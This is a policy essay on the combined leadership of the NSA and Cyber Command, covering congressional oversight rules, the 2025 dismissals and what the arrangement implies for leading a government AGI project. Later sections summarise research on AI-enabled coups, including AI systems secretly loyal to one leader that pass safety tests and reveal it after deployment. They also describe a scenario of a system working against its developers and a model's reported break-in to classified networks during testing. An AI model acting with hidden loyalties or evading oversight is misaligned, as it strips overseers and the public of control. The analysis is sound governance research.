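Outsiders can rarely judge how the leader of the NSA and Cyber Command uses his powers, so they rely on Congress and the President to hold him to account. Defenders of the combined post think this is easier with one officer, who can't blame a rival when something goes wrong. Critics worry that one officer can steer what each part of Congress learns, and that a President who wants obedience from both organizations needs to replace only one person.

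### What Congress hears, and when

The NSA and Cyber Command answer to different congressional committees. The House and Senate intelligence committees review spying and covert action. The Armed Services and Appropriations committees of both chambers, known together as the defense committees, review military operations.

The U.S. Code's *Reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions* requires the head of each agency involved in ordinary spying to keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed". This includes reporting significant planned activities and significant failures. The committees can also ask for any material about an activity, including its legal basis. However, an agency may withhold some details to protect its sources.

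The rules are strictest for covert action. The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* defines this as activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the American role. The President must find in writing that the action is necessary for a foreign policy objective and important to national security. The finding must name every agency with a significant part in the action, and except in an emergency it can't approve an action that has already happened.

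The President must normally report the finding to the intelligence committees before the action starts. In extraordinary circumstances he may tell only eight congressional leaders. He must then give his reasons in writing, and within 180 days he must either inform the full committees or justify the secrecy again. If he gives no advance notice, he must inform the committees later and explain the delay. These rules also apply to cyber capabilities used for covert action, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2018).

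A secret military operation can look much like a covert action but follows looser rules, because the definition of covert action excludes "traditional" military activities. Lawyers could dispute whether that exception covered attacks on computer networks, which had little history as a military activity. Congress settled the matter in 2018, and Section 394 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code (*Authorities concerning military cyber operations*) now counts clandestine military operations in cyberspace as traditional military activity. The President or the Secretary of Defense can authorize such an operation, and the Secretary must cover it in a quarterly briefing to the defense committees.

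Section 395 of the U.S. Code requires faster notice of "sensitive" military cyber operations, which the Secretary must report in writing to the defense committees within 48 hours afterward. An operation is sensitive if it targets a country or terrorist group that the United States is not openly fighting and rates medium or high on at least one of several measures, including harm to bystanders, political retaliation, unwanted detection, and intelligence gain or loss. Section 396 also requires notice within 48 hours after the use of an approved cyber weapon, even in an open war. Both sections exempt covert action, which has its own rules.

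### One operation under different rules

Suppose a country that the United States is not fighting keeps its missile designs on a server. American hackers break in and copy the designs. Months later they corrupt the files so that the missiles will fail, and the United States never admits to any of it.

| What officials call it | Who must approve it under these laws | Who in Congress hears | When |
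|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence collection (copying the files) | Nobody in particular | Intelligence committees | Continuously, including significant plans |
| Covert action (corrupting the files) | The President, in a finding | Intelligence committees, or eight leaders | Normally before it starts |
| Military operation (corrupting the files) | The President or the Secretary of Defense | Defense committees | Within 48 hours afterward if sensitive, otherwise at the quarterly briefing |

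Copying the files is fairly clearly collection, but corrupting them could be either covert action or a military operation. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community: Selected Definitions* notes that the distinction between covert and clandestine activities "can sometimes raise uncertainties". The limits in section 394 do little to settle the classification, because a clandestine military operation can qualify if it is part of a plan that the President or the Secretary has approved or directed.

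The choice matters because the intelligence committees would normally hear about a covert action while they could still object, whereas the defense committees would probably learn of the military version after the files were ruined. *The Domestic Legal Framework*, a Hoover Institution paper, distinguishes rules about how the executive branch makes decisions from rules that force it to share information with Congress. The law on covert action includes both kinds, since the President has to make a finding and then report it. Section 395 requires only the report. An official who is in a hurry or expects the intelligence committees to object therefore has a reason to prefer the military route.

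The intelligence committees may also resent being left out. *The Bloody Nose* (2019), a law journal article about section 395, describes a hypothetical in which an intelligence committee staffer emails the legal adviser to an agency that supported a military cyber operation, accusing the agency of breaking the law by not telling the committee. Under the dual hat, the NSA could easily be that agency.

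### Whether a shared leader makes the choice easier

The shared leader can't choose the rules for a major operation alone, because the President has to approve a covert action and the President or the Secretary has to authorize a clandestine military operation. But he can shape the proposal that reaches them, and he has people who could carry out the operation either way. If the NSA and Cyber Command had separate leaders, the commander would have to ask the NSA director for access to the server. A director who thought Cyber Command was avoiding the intelligence committees could refuse, or could tell the committees.

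The shared leader has the most freedom early in an intrusion. Section 394 lets the military enter a network to prepare for a later operation, and the defense committees hear about that work. If the NSA enters the same network to collect intelligence, the intelligence committees hear about it. The two kinds of entry look alike, as Watford argues, so the leader could describe the same weeks of quiet access as collection or as preparation without another leader's agreement.

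Cyber Command can't use its own statute to take over the NSA's spying. This is one safeguard, but it depends on someone deciding honestly what counts as spying.

The shared leader may also influence whether Congress gets the 48-hour notice. Section 395 does not specify who estimates the intelligence gain or loss. If his staff rated the loss of a source as low, and no other measure reached medium, the Secretary would not have to notify Congress. A separate NSA director could dispute a low rating, since the NSA would be losing the source. Even if the rating were high, the notice would go only to the defense committees, although the intelligence committees would probably care more about what the NSA had lost.

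On the other hand, the shared leader knows about both halves of an operation and has duties to both sets of committees. As NSA director, he must keep the intelligence committees informed about the agency's part, and he can't say he doesn't know what Cyber Command did with the access, as a separate director might truthfully say. Members of both sets of committees can also ask him the same question and compare his answers, though they would have to share secrets with each other to do it.

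Because the notices are secret, outsiders can't tell whether any shared leader has chosen an operation's label to avoid a committee's oversight. The opportunity to do so seems real, but it comes mainly from the difference between the rules, which would remain after a split. Congress could do more by requiring that section 395 notices also go to the intelligence committees than by splitting the post. An AGI project would need a similar rule, because one system could gather intelligence and act on it within a single task, leaving officials to decide afterward how to label the operation.

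*How to Do It?*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, called congressional oversight of intelligence "dysfunctional" and warned that divided oversight could undo the benefits of unified management. The commission proposed a larger change, either one joint intelligence committee or a single committee in each chamber that would both set policy and control the money. Some members would also have sat on the Armed Services Committees, which might have helped with operations that cross the line between intelligence and military activity. Congress has kept the separate committees.

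### The dismissals of April 2025

The President can also hold the officer to account by removing him. On April 3, 2025, Trump dismissed Haugh from both posts and also dismissed Wendy Noble, the NSA's civilian deputy director. Haugh had been in charge for just over a year. Neither the White House nor the Pentagon gave a reason, according to *Trump fires NSA chief, far-right activist takes credit* (Hubenko, 2025).

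Laura Loomer, the activist in that headline, had met Trump the day before. She told the Washington Post that she had urged him to dismiss Haugh, Noble and several National Security Council staff members, according to Uren (2025) in *MAGA's NSA Purge Will Get Messy*. She wrote on X that the two NSA leaders had been "disloyal to President Trump", but she offered no evidence, according to Myre (2025) in *Trump fires National Security Agency chief Gen. Timothy Haugh*.

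She complained that Biden had appointed Haugh and that General Milley, who had not certified the attempted split in 2020, had picked him. Milley had since become a critic of Trump. But recommending officers for senior posts was part of Milley's job as Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, so his support is weak evidence of Haugh's loyalties.

Trump acknowledged that Loomer had made recommendations but said personnel decisions were his own. The timing makes her influence plausible, though he had already dismissed several other senior officers since January, including General C.Q. Brown, Milley's successor as Chairman.

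Senior Democrats on the armed services and intelligence committees protested Haugh's removal. Jack Reed of the Senate Armed Services Committee said he was "alarmed and angered". Jim Himes of the House Intelligence Committee feared that Trump had removed Haugh for being honest and following the law, and demanded an immediate explanation. The protests did not get Haugh reinstated, though a commander with no role at the NSA might have had fewer defenders.

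The dismissals also prevented Gates's 2009 plan for a vacancy, under which each organization would have been run by its own deputy. Trump had dismissed Noble too, and Hartman became acting head of both organizations. For just over 11 months, neither had a leader whom the Senate had confirmed for the job.

An acting leader is in a weak position to resist the White House, particularly if he hopes for the permanent post, as Hartman may have. Intelligence Online reported in July 2026 that the NSA had lost nearly 2,000 people since Trump's return to office. The vacancy probably didn't cause most of those losses, since the administration was cutting staff across the government, but a confirmed director might have been better placed to argue against them.

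### How senators questioned Rudd

Rudd had to appear before two Senate committees, Armed Services on January 15, 2026, and Intelligence two weeks later. At the first hearing, Senator Elissa Slotkin asked him to affirm that the government would not use the NSA's capabilities for domestic spying. He replied that he would follow the Constitution and the law (Nextgov, *Rudd defends qualifications to lead NSA, Cyber Command at confirmation hearing*, 2026).

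At the second hearing, Senator Ron Wyden asked whether Rudd would "insist that there be a judicial warrant" if someone directed him to target people in the United States. Rudd promised to carry out the NSA's foreign intelligence mission under its authorities and "within all applicable laws", according to Newsday (2026). Wyden replied that this did not come close to answering the question. Senators also wanted Rudd to tell them if the White House tried to change surveillance policy without Congress's consent.

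A promise to follow the law protects people only as far as the law does under the administration's reading of it. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, for example, lets the NSA collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant, including their emails to someone in Ohio. Members of both parties have tried to require a warrant before officials search the collected material for Americans' messages, and intelligence officials have resisted. Wyden wanted a commitment that would hold whatever the administration's lawyers said, and Rudd didn't give one.

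Wyden also objected to Rudd's lack of experience in cyber operations and signals intelligence. In a statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Senate confirms Joshua Rudd to run NSA and Cyber Command*, he wrote that there was "simply no time for on-the-job learning" and that the potential for abuse of the NSA's powers was "enormous". The Senate usually approves nominees for the job by voice vote, but Wyden forced a recorded one. Senators confirmed Rudd by 71 to 29 on March 10, 2026, as The Record's *Rudd confirmed to head NSA, Cyber Command after near year-long vacancy* also reports.

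Slotkin voted for Rudd. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Gen. Joshua Rudd confirmed as NSA, Cyber Command head* quotes her as saying that he had answered her question appropriately and that "a lot of others who have sat in that chair have not". Rudd gave her and Wyden much the same answer, so the two senators seem to have disagreed about how much to expect from a nominee.

Congress had a stronger hold over the NSA a few months later, because Section 702 needed renewal. An agency can't replace a lapsed surveillance law as easily as a nominee can satisfy senators with careful answers at a hearing. Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026, at least for a time. Mike Masnick of the technology site Techdirt blames Trump's attempt to tie the renewal to a voting bill. The day before the lapse, the Associated Press' *FISA spy program at risk over Trump's pick of Pulte* (2026) reported that Trump's choice of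 an acting Director of National Intelligence also endangered the renewal.

### Whether two posts would be harder to capture

The dismissals are the critics' best evidence. Trump removed the leader of both organizations by dismissing one officer. If each had had its own leader, he could have dismissed the NSA director and left Cyber Command under a confirmed commander. To replace both leaders, he would have had to find two willing candidates and get both through the Senate.

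Uren, by contrast, expected Trump to end the dual hat because a split would let Trump give the NSA to a civilian personally loyal to him, rather than to an officer who had sworn an oath to the Constitution. Uren's sources named two possible directors, Ezra Cohen and Trae Stephens, neither of whom was a military officer.

Trump instead kept the dual hat and chose a career soldier, so Uren's prediction was wrong. Part of Uren's argument is still sound, because Cyber Command's leader has to be a senior officer, which rules out most political allies. The point about the oath is weaker, since civilian officials also swear one to the Constitution.

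Military habits can also make an officer less willing to question a policy. When Senator Angus King asked whether the NSA and Cyber Command should have a policy of deterring attacks with offensive operations, Rudd said he didn't know whether it was his role to have an opinion. King asked, "Are you simply a lever puller?" An officer who leaves policy to civilians may stay out of party politics, but he may also be slow to object when they want something unwise.

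The post of Director of National Intelligence shows that separating roles can do little by itself to limit political control. By law, the director can't also run an intelligence agency, but Presidents can still fill the post with people they trust. The Congressional Research Service (2023) lists two acting directors in a row in 2019 and 2020. Trump appointed Bill Pulte as acting director in June 2026, and Jay Clayton held the post by November. In *Pulte Appointment Underscores Need to Reform Section 702 Spying*, Richman (2026) called Pulte "entirely unqualified", though this is not a neutral assessment because Richman was writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns against surveillance. The law requires anyone nominated as director to have extensive national security expertise, but an acting director may never be nominated.

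A combined post may attract more scrutiny. Rudd faced two committees and a recorded vote, while nominees for two less powerful jobs might each have been approved with little attention. But the scrutiny produced few firm commitments, and the Senate confirmed him easily.

Splitting the post would probably make political control slightly harder. A President would need two cooperative leaders, and dismissing one would at least warn the other. But Trump removed two NSA leaders and several White House staff members within about a day, so one more dismissal wouldn't have been much of an obstacle. A law requiring the President to give both sets of committees written reasons before removing either leader would probably help more.

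### The combination that Congress banned in 2004

Congress protected the dual hat in 2016, but in 2004 it had broken up another combined post. The Director of Central Intelligence ran the CIA, coordinated the other intelligence agencies and served as the President's main intelligence adviser. A memo published by the National Security Archive shows that Clark Clifford, a presidential adviser, proposed separating these jobs as early as 1961.

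The 9/11 Commission thought that no recent director had done all three jobs effectively, and that coordination usually suffered. It gave four reasons for taking the CIA away from the national director:

- The national director had to oversee intelligence collection inside the United States, a role that law and custom kept away from the head of the CIA.
- The CIA competed with other agencies for money, so a national director who also ran it would be judging a contest that he had entered.
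- Covert operations needed close attention, which other people could give them.
- Rebuilding the CIA's spying and analysis was a full-time job.

The Commission accepted that a director without a major agency might have a weaker base of support. In April 2004, George Tenet, who then held the combined post, warned that an extra layer of staff would create "another gap and a distance" between analysis and operations, according to Government Executive's *CIA director advises caution in overhaul of intelligence bureaucracy* (2004). He also urged reformers not to separate capabilities from the chain of command that used them. Officers who have led the NSA and Cyber Command later defended the dual hat with similar arguments.

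Congress sided with the Commission and separated the two jobs. *Director of National Intelligence*, section 3023 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, bars the new director from also heading the CIA or any other part of the intelligence community. The ban covers the NSA, but it doesn't stop the NSA's director from also commanding a military force. Unlike the 2016 law on the dual hat, it sets no conditions for officials to certify.

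Congress was responding to different concerns in 2004 and 2016. The 2004 reform followed a public inquiry into the whole intelligence system after the September 11 attacks. Congress worried that nobody was managing the agencies as a whole, and the CIA could keep working if its head stopped trying to manage them all. In 2016 the Armed Services Committees worried that Cyber Command would fail without the NSA's people, tools and access. The law they wrote reflects their responsibility for military readiness.

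The conflicts of interest were also different. The Director of Central Intelligence led one agency and judged its claims against those of 14 others, so it was easy to predict that he might favor his own. The dual-hatted officer leads both sides when the NSA wants to protect a source and Cyber Command wants to attack, so he has less reason to favor either. The Commission's objection applies much more to him when other military commands want the NSA's help, because he decides how much they get while running a command that competes with them for it.

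The Commission wanted a new National Counterterrorism Center to bring intelligence analysis and operational planning together under one head, while the CIA, the FBI and the military would carry out the plans. Even so, it warned that the center might "concentrate too much power in one place" and said that law or executive order had to define the center's authority. The dual-hatted officer has more power than the Commission proposed for the center's head, because his organizations collect the intelligence, plan the operations and carry them out.

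## Who would lead a government AGI project

Because the 9/11 Commission had specified what the head of its counterterrorism center would do, it could warn that the center might have too much power. Proposals for a government AGI project are usually vaguer about what the leader could order, though they go into detail about money, secrecy and the race with China. "Leader" could mean someone who runs the laboratory but has no say in how the government uses the system, or someone who approves every use but manages no researchers.

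### Six powers over one system

Suppose the government has built a system that can find a way into most computer networks and understand whatever it reads there. Someone has to hold each of these powers over it:

1. Building it. The builder hires the researchers, spends the budget and decides whose instructions the system learns to follow.
2. Deciding who may use it. The State Department might want its help with a treaty negotiation, and somebody has to say yes or no.
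3. Directing operations with it, such as ordering it to shut down a foreign air-defense network.
4. Receiving the intelligence it produces and choosing who else sees it.
5. Securing it. A thief who copied the model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, could run the whole system elsewhere. The people who guard against this can probably also read the logs of who asked the system to do what.
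6. Reporting on it to superiors, including what it can do and what has gone wrong.

The officer who leads the NSA and Cyber Command holds some version of all six for their hacking tools, but he answers to different civilians in each job.

Some of these powers go together naturally. The builders probably have to help secure the system, since they know best how someone might steal it. Having one person both direct operations and report on them is more worrying, as critics of the dual hat argue. Building the system and controlling access to it may be the most dangerous combination. A leader with both powers could train a much better version, keep it for his own office and give everyone else the old one.

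A government could deliberately separate the powers. For example, it could restrict a single project to the first and most expensive stage of training, and have private companies compete to turn the result into products. The project's leader would then control much of the system's development and some of its security, but not its uses. The restriction would be hard to enforce because the project would have the most capable system.

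### Proposals for a government project

The best-known forecast of a government AGI project is *Situational Awareness* (2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He expected the United States to have one in some form by 2027 or 2028, because he thought no start-up could safely handle superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. He imagined the leading AI companies working with the Defense Department somewhat as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, so that private staff would do much of the building under government control. He also argued that technology this powerful needs a proper chain of command, which would presumably end with the President. That leaves open which official below the President would run the project, and whether that official would also direct operations that use the system.

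Later in 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) quotes this recommendation as part of a wider habit of comparing AI to nuclear weapons. The commission named no leader for the program, but it wanted Congress to give the executive branch long-term authority to contract with AI and data center companies, and to have the Secretary of Defense give their supplies the highest priority.

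General Leslie Groves, who led the Manhattan Project, had very broad powers. He oversaw construction, security and intelligence on Germany's atomic research, and a committee he set up recommended target cities in Japan. But Secretary of War Henry Stimson removed Kyoto from the target list over Groves's objections. Stimson had visited the city and could judge its importance for himself, whereas the superiors of an AGI project's leader might depend on that leader for nearly everything they knew about the system.

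*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues, describes command in more detail, though as a forecast rather than a recommendation. A leaked memo reveals that a leading company's newest system may be working against its developers. The government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. The White House also considers replacing the chief executive but backs down when employees protest. The committee then decides whether to keep using the suspect system, and the story has a different ending for each choice.

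In the scenario, the company's written rules for the AI are vague about whom it should obey, but they seem to put the company's leadership at the top. A few executives might therefore be able to use the system against everyone else on the committee. This is a good reason to write down the system's chain of command as well as the staff's, since the committee's votes on policy mean little if the system follows one member's orders.

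Proposals from 2026 would change who owns the project or which countries join it. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) wants the government to nationalize the AI companies, which he describes as a dangerous enterprise embedding itself in the security state. Public ownership would transfer the companies' powers to the government, but someone would still have to divide those powers. If the Defense Department ran the companies, nationalization would tie AI more closely to the security state.

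*The International AGI Project Series* (2026), by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, considers a project run by several governments. Forethought described the series as unfinished and did not plan to continue it. One part, *An international project to develop AGI*, includes a draft treaty in plain English. A treaty is a natural place to settle who holds each power, because governments that don't fully trust each other will want this in writing. It would probably also rule out a single military commander, since few countries would let another country's general direct operations with a system they had helped pay for.

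The Manhattan Project is the usual historical comparison in this debate. Aschenbrenner, the commission and Forethought do not base their cases on the dual hat, so applying its history to an AGI project is an inference from similar arguments about power.

### One chain of command

The arguments for a single chain of command resemble those for the dual hat. For example, both are meant to make clear who is responsible when something goes wrong. A chain of command also connects the project to an elected President, whereas a company's chief executive answers to a board and investors. Gibbons points out that executives such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic already decide on their own to release models that could eventually harm millions of people. Someone alarmed by this could reasonably prefer a general who takes orders from the Secretary of Defense.

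Supporters of a single chain of command can also appeal to speed. *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is ‘probably needed’* (Otto, 2026) reports that Nakasone, who now sits on OpenAI's board, said intruders took hours to spread through a network after getting in in 2018, but an average of 29 minutes by 2025. He said this left defenders with much less time than they once expected. If two leaders needed an hour to agree on a response, the intruder would already have spread through the network.

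But a single leader who needed an hour to decide would also be too late. When events move this fast, someone has to decide in advance what the system may do by itself, and two leaders could agree on that before a crisis. The faster the system acts, the more its standing instructions matter and the less it matters how many people give orders in the moment. Speed is a better argument for a single commander in an unplanned crisis that lasts several hours.

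The President alone can order the launch of nuclear weapons, which is the clearest case of one person holding enormous power. Gibbons thinks the comparison with AI is useful mainly as a warning about giving one person so much responsibility. She notes that members of Congress have proposed limiting the President's authority to use nuclear weapons first, that most Americans are uncomfortable with sole authority, and that in some other nuclear-armed countries more than one person makes the decision.

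Even in the American system, the President's sole authority covers only one of the six powers, ordering a launch. The Department of Energy builds the warheads, the military guards the missiles and would fire them, and the intelligence agencies report on what other countries are doing. The nuclear example therefore supports giving one person the final say over an operation, but it gives little support to making that person also responsible for building the system, securing it and reporting on it.

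### Systems loyal to one person

A military chain of command also relies on people who can refuse an illegal order. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this protection. A leader who wants to seize power today needs soldiers to surround buildings, officials to keep the government running and technicians to control communications. If enough of them refuse, the coup fails. A leader whose AI systems could do all this work would need far fewer people to cooperate.

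Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. In one, a head of state or military commander could openly replace staff with AI systems that obey him personally. In another, the leader of an AI project could build systems that are secretly loyal to him. These systems might pass every safety test and reveal their loyalty only after the military had put them into service. If AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, a hidden loyalty could also spread to later generations.

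The third way is for a few officials to keep the best AI for themselves and use it to plan strategy, design weapons, persuade the public or break into rivals' networks. The system wouldn't have to be loyal to anyone in particular, and each step might look like a legitimate use of it. By the time Congress or the courts objected, those officials might have much better advice and information than anyone trying to stop them.

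Each of these risks depends on a different power from the list above. The person who builds the system is best placed to install a secret loyalty, while the person who controls access can keep the strongest version from everyone else. The person who secures the system could help either of them by hiding the logs. An honest head of security who reported to neither of them would be a serious obstacle to both plans.

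Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects adopt and enforce rules against helping anyone seize power, check their systems for secret loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several independent parties. They also recommend that governments set principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. If two companies supplied the software for different military units, a secret loyalty in one company's system would not give that company's leader control of all the units.

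The safeguards have drawbacks. Each additional group with access is one more that foreign spies could steal secrets from. The project could reduce this danger by letting outsiders send questions to the system without sharing its weights, but the outsiders would then have to trust the project to connect them to the real system. Buying from several suppliers is also harder if the government has already merged the leading companies into one project.

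A rule requiring the system to obey the law would have the same weakness as Rudd's promise to do so, especially if the project leader's own lawyer interpreted the law. It would be more useful for the system to refuse certain requests, such as to help hide records from Congress, even if a lawyer said they were legal.

The argument depends on AI becoming capable enough to replace soldiers and officials, and nobody knows when that will happen. The third route needs the least AI progress, since a small group could gain an advantage from better planning and hacking while still relying on human staff. This route also requires no deception during training. For a government project, controlling who gets access may therefore be the most urgent of these problems, even though secret loyalties sound more frightening.

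### Whether to have one project at all

Some of the same researchers think that having more than one project is probably safest. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares merging Western AGI development into one project with keeping several. It tentatively concludes that merging would be harmful overall because it would concentrate power, but it calls the question very uncertain.

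According to Forethought, merging projects would remove competitors with both the skill to spot wrongdoing and a reason to expose it. The surviving project would face less pressure to sell its best systems, so the rest of the world would have worse AI. It would probably also grow closer to the government, because a President has limited attention and can get more involved in one project than in five.

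The main argument for merging AGI projects is that companies racing each other may cut corners on safety. Forethought accepts that a single project would reduce this pressure, but thinks that regulation could too, and that companies sometimes compete to look safer. Pooling the West's computing power might increase its lead over China, but it might also prompt China to merge its own efforts and try harder to steal American models.

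The effect on security is also uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to guard and could use the government's best protection, but it would be a more valuable target. A very large project might even have more staff and buildings for spies to exploit than several smaller ones combined.

A well-designed single project could have limits on its power, such as a ban on political lobbying or a duty to let other companies sell access to its models. Forethought doubts that such rules would last, since a project could ignore them once it was powerful enough. Competition can restrain companies without a rule that a government could repeal, because a company that treats its customers badly may lose them to a rival. This is probably the best argument for several projects. It is weaker if the President can pressure all the companies at once, because they might compete for customers while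 doing what the government wants.

The number of projects and the number of leaders are separate questions. The government could run one project under a board whose members hold different powers, or it could put one official in charge of three competing companies. A board running a single project might be safer in some ways, although Forethought's concerns about the lack of competitors would still apply. An official who controlled three companies could decide which one got new computing power and punish any that exposed his mistakes.

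### How things stand in late 2026

The US government does not appear to have a project to build AGI. The closest public program is probably the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025 and which the Department of Energy leads. The order, reprinted in Ballotpedia's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), describes a race for global dominance in AI, but the program is mainly meant to use AI to speed up scientific research. A secret AGI project is possible, though its data centers would be hard to hide.

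For now, different people hold the six powers over the most capable systems:

| Power | Main holder in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Building | Private companies |
| Deciding who may use them | The companies, with voluntary government reviews |
| Directing operations | For military operations in computer networks, Rudd as head of Cyber Command |
| Receiving intelligence | Rudd's NSA and the other intelligence agencies |
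| Securing | Mainly the companies |
| Reporting to the President | A White House task force under Jay Clayton |

Trump announced the task force, which he calls the Super Intelligence Force, on October 4, 2026. Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that the role would have him lead broad discussions on domestic technology and economic policy, which is unusual for an intelligence chief.

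The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, director of the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles (ABC News, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal*, 2026).

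The task force mostly coordinates and advises. Its charter, adopted on October 15, gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the task force asked the President's science advisers to study the risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The third area might cover who may give a powerful system orders.

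Clayton and his colleagues warned AI companies that they would not tolerate late notice of incidents or a failure to take responsibility. But the first meeting did not cover any new laws or rules, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Without them, it is unclear what would happen to a company that ignored the warning. Kupor and other officials are relying partly on outside audits and reports to company boards, which they think could have serious consequences under securities law.

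Michael is in charge of building a system for companies to warn the government early about break-ins and other problems. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, describes him as one of the officials most wary of new regulation, while Bessent and Wiles have encouraged some oversight. A system designed by someone worried about slowing companies down will probably require less of them, though Michael may still build a good one, since the Pentagon also wants to know about dangerous models.

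The task force has much less power than an AGI project's leader would. It can't order a company to train a model or tell Cyber Command to use one. But Clayton coordinates the intelligence agencies, leads the main AI policy group and temporarily runs the White House cyber office, so he would be well placed to influence who led an AGI project if the government started one.

The NSA has a more direct role in judging new models. A June 2026 executive order told several agencies to draft a voluntary system for companies to disclose their models. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists the NSA, the Defense Department, the Treasury and the National Institute of Standards and Technology among those agencies. According to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, the NSA will use a secret test to decide which models count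 as frontier models, the most advanced ones.

The Commerce Department manages the reviews, and Curi reports that it has already reviewed top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. This seems sensible because it keeps the final review outside the intelligence agencies. But Rudd's NSA staff could still learn early what a new model can do, and he also leads Cyber Command, which might want to use a model that is especially good at breaking into networks.

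Both of Rudd's organizations are expanding their AI work. The NSA has had an Artificial Intelligence Security Center since 2023, and one of its five new mission centers is for AI. The agency had chosen that center's chief by mid-September 2026, according to Matishak. Nakasone called the reorganization "probably necessary" but said its success would depend on how the agency carried it out. He also pointed out that 13.5% of the government's national security workforce could retire immediately, which may make it harder to staff new centers.

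Cyber Command created the post of chief AI officer in 2025 and in September 2026 gave it to Ronzelle Green, previously an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the command requested $5 million for AI in cyber operations in fiscal 2026 and $138 million in fiscal 2027. The command wants AI that can help operators sort through large amounts of data and respond to threats faster than people can. Even the larger request is small compared with the cost of building the most advanced models, so the command will probably have to adapt models that companies have built.

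Green also has to find out what AI projects the command already has, which are spread across the organization. One official told Matishak that everyone was "doing their own 'home brew' thing". Some of Matishak's sources want Green to bring these efforts together. Rudd could go further and have the NSA's new AI center and Green's office share models, data and staff. That would save money and avoid duplicate work, but it would make Cyber Command's AI depend on the NSA just as Congress is pushing the command to build its own tools.

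## How far the precedent applies to AGI

The officer who leads the NSA and Cyber Command directs tens of thousands of people and the hacking tools they use. The leader of an AGI project might direct a system that does most of the work itself. People who agree on all the facts about the dual hat could still disagree about what it implies for such a project. They could favor one commander, separate posts from the start, or a combined post that the government divides once conditions set in advance are met, or they could reject the comparison as useless.

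### Four readings of the same record

The best argument for a single commander is that officials with access to the classified record have repeatedly chosen to keep one. The Obama administration, the Biden administration and both Trump administrations reviewed the dual hat, and none ended it, even though some of their officials had wanted to. But these administrations were weighing a shared leader against the disruption of a split, because the two organizations had already grown together. Starting a new AGI project with separate leaders would cause no such disruption. The administrations' choices are therefore good evidence that a split would be disruptive, but weaker evidence that combining the posts was wise.

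The difficulty of splitting the posts later is also the best argument for creating separate ones at the start. In 2010, when Cyber Command was small and new, choosing a second leader would have been fairly easy. Fifteen years later, officials reportedly thought a split would take up to six years. But Cyber Command could hardly have started without the NSA's people and access, and the operational arm of an AGI project would likewise begin by borrowing nearly everything from the builders. If only one of the two leaders understands the system they share, the other may not be independent in practice.

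Congress allowed the posts to be separated only after officials certified that six conditions had been met. This requirement had one clear success, in December 2020, when the need for the signature of the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs stopped a hasty split. But nobody has certified the conditions in almost ten years, and none of them concerns the abuse of power. Nor does anyone have to review the merger, so it could last indefinitely even though it is formally conditional.

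The precedent is relevant to AGI, though someone could reject the comparison altogether because a general can't copy himself a million times or do without most of his staff. Much of the dispute over the dual hat concerns what superiors can learn from a subordinate who controls the information, and what happens to an arrangement that nobody has to renew. An AGI project would have both problems. A safeguard that has failed against an ordinary general probably won't hold against a leader with a far more capable system, so the precedent can at least rule some safeguards out.

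### What the two cases share

The NSA and Cyber Command come into conflict because an attack can destroy the access that spies were using. An attack wouldn't use up an AI system in this way. An AGI project could run one copy to read a foreign army's email and another to plan an attack on its radar, and neither copy would interfere with the other. An attack could still destroy the access that the copies had gained to foreign networks, so commanders would sometimes have to weigh its benefits against the intelligence they would lose. An attack might also show an adversary what the system could do.

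The copies would also compete for computers. The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*, citing the New York Times, describes an early version of this problem. US intelligence agencies had too few of Nvidia's latest chips to run current models from OpenAI and others, whereas Anthropic's Mythos model could run on older chips. In an AGI project, the leader of both missions would decide which mission got the chips. A superior could check that decision fairly easily, because computing time is much simpler to measure than the value of a secret source.

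The dual hat was also supposed to be temporary but has lasted, and the same could happen to a combined AGI post. That doesn't prove that something went wrong. Chesney writes that few people early on expected such a close relationship to suit a world in which great powers hack each other constantly without going to war. The dual hat may have lasted because it worked well or because nobody had to renew it. The founders of an AGI project could avoid this uncertainty by setting an expiry date for the combined post.

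Secrecy is a closer parallel. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner said Rudd had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that an anonymous US official then told The Economist's defense editor that Warner had misunderstood, and that the work was part of an authorized effort to test the security of internal networks. Warner holds one of the most senior oversight jobs in Congress, but he was relying on what one officer had told him, and the public had only his account and the official's to go on.

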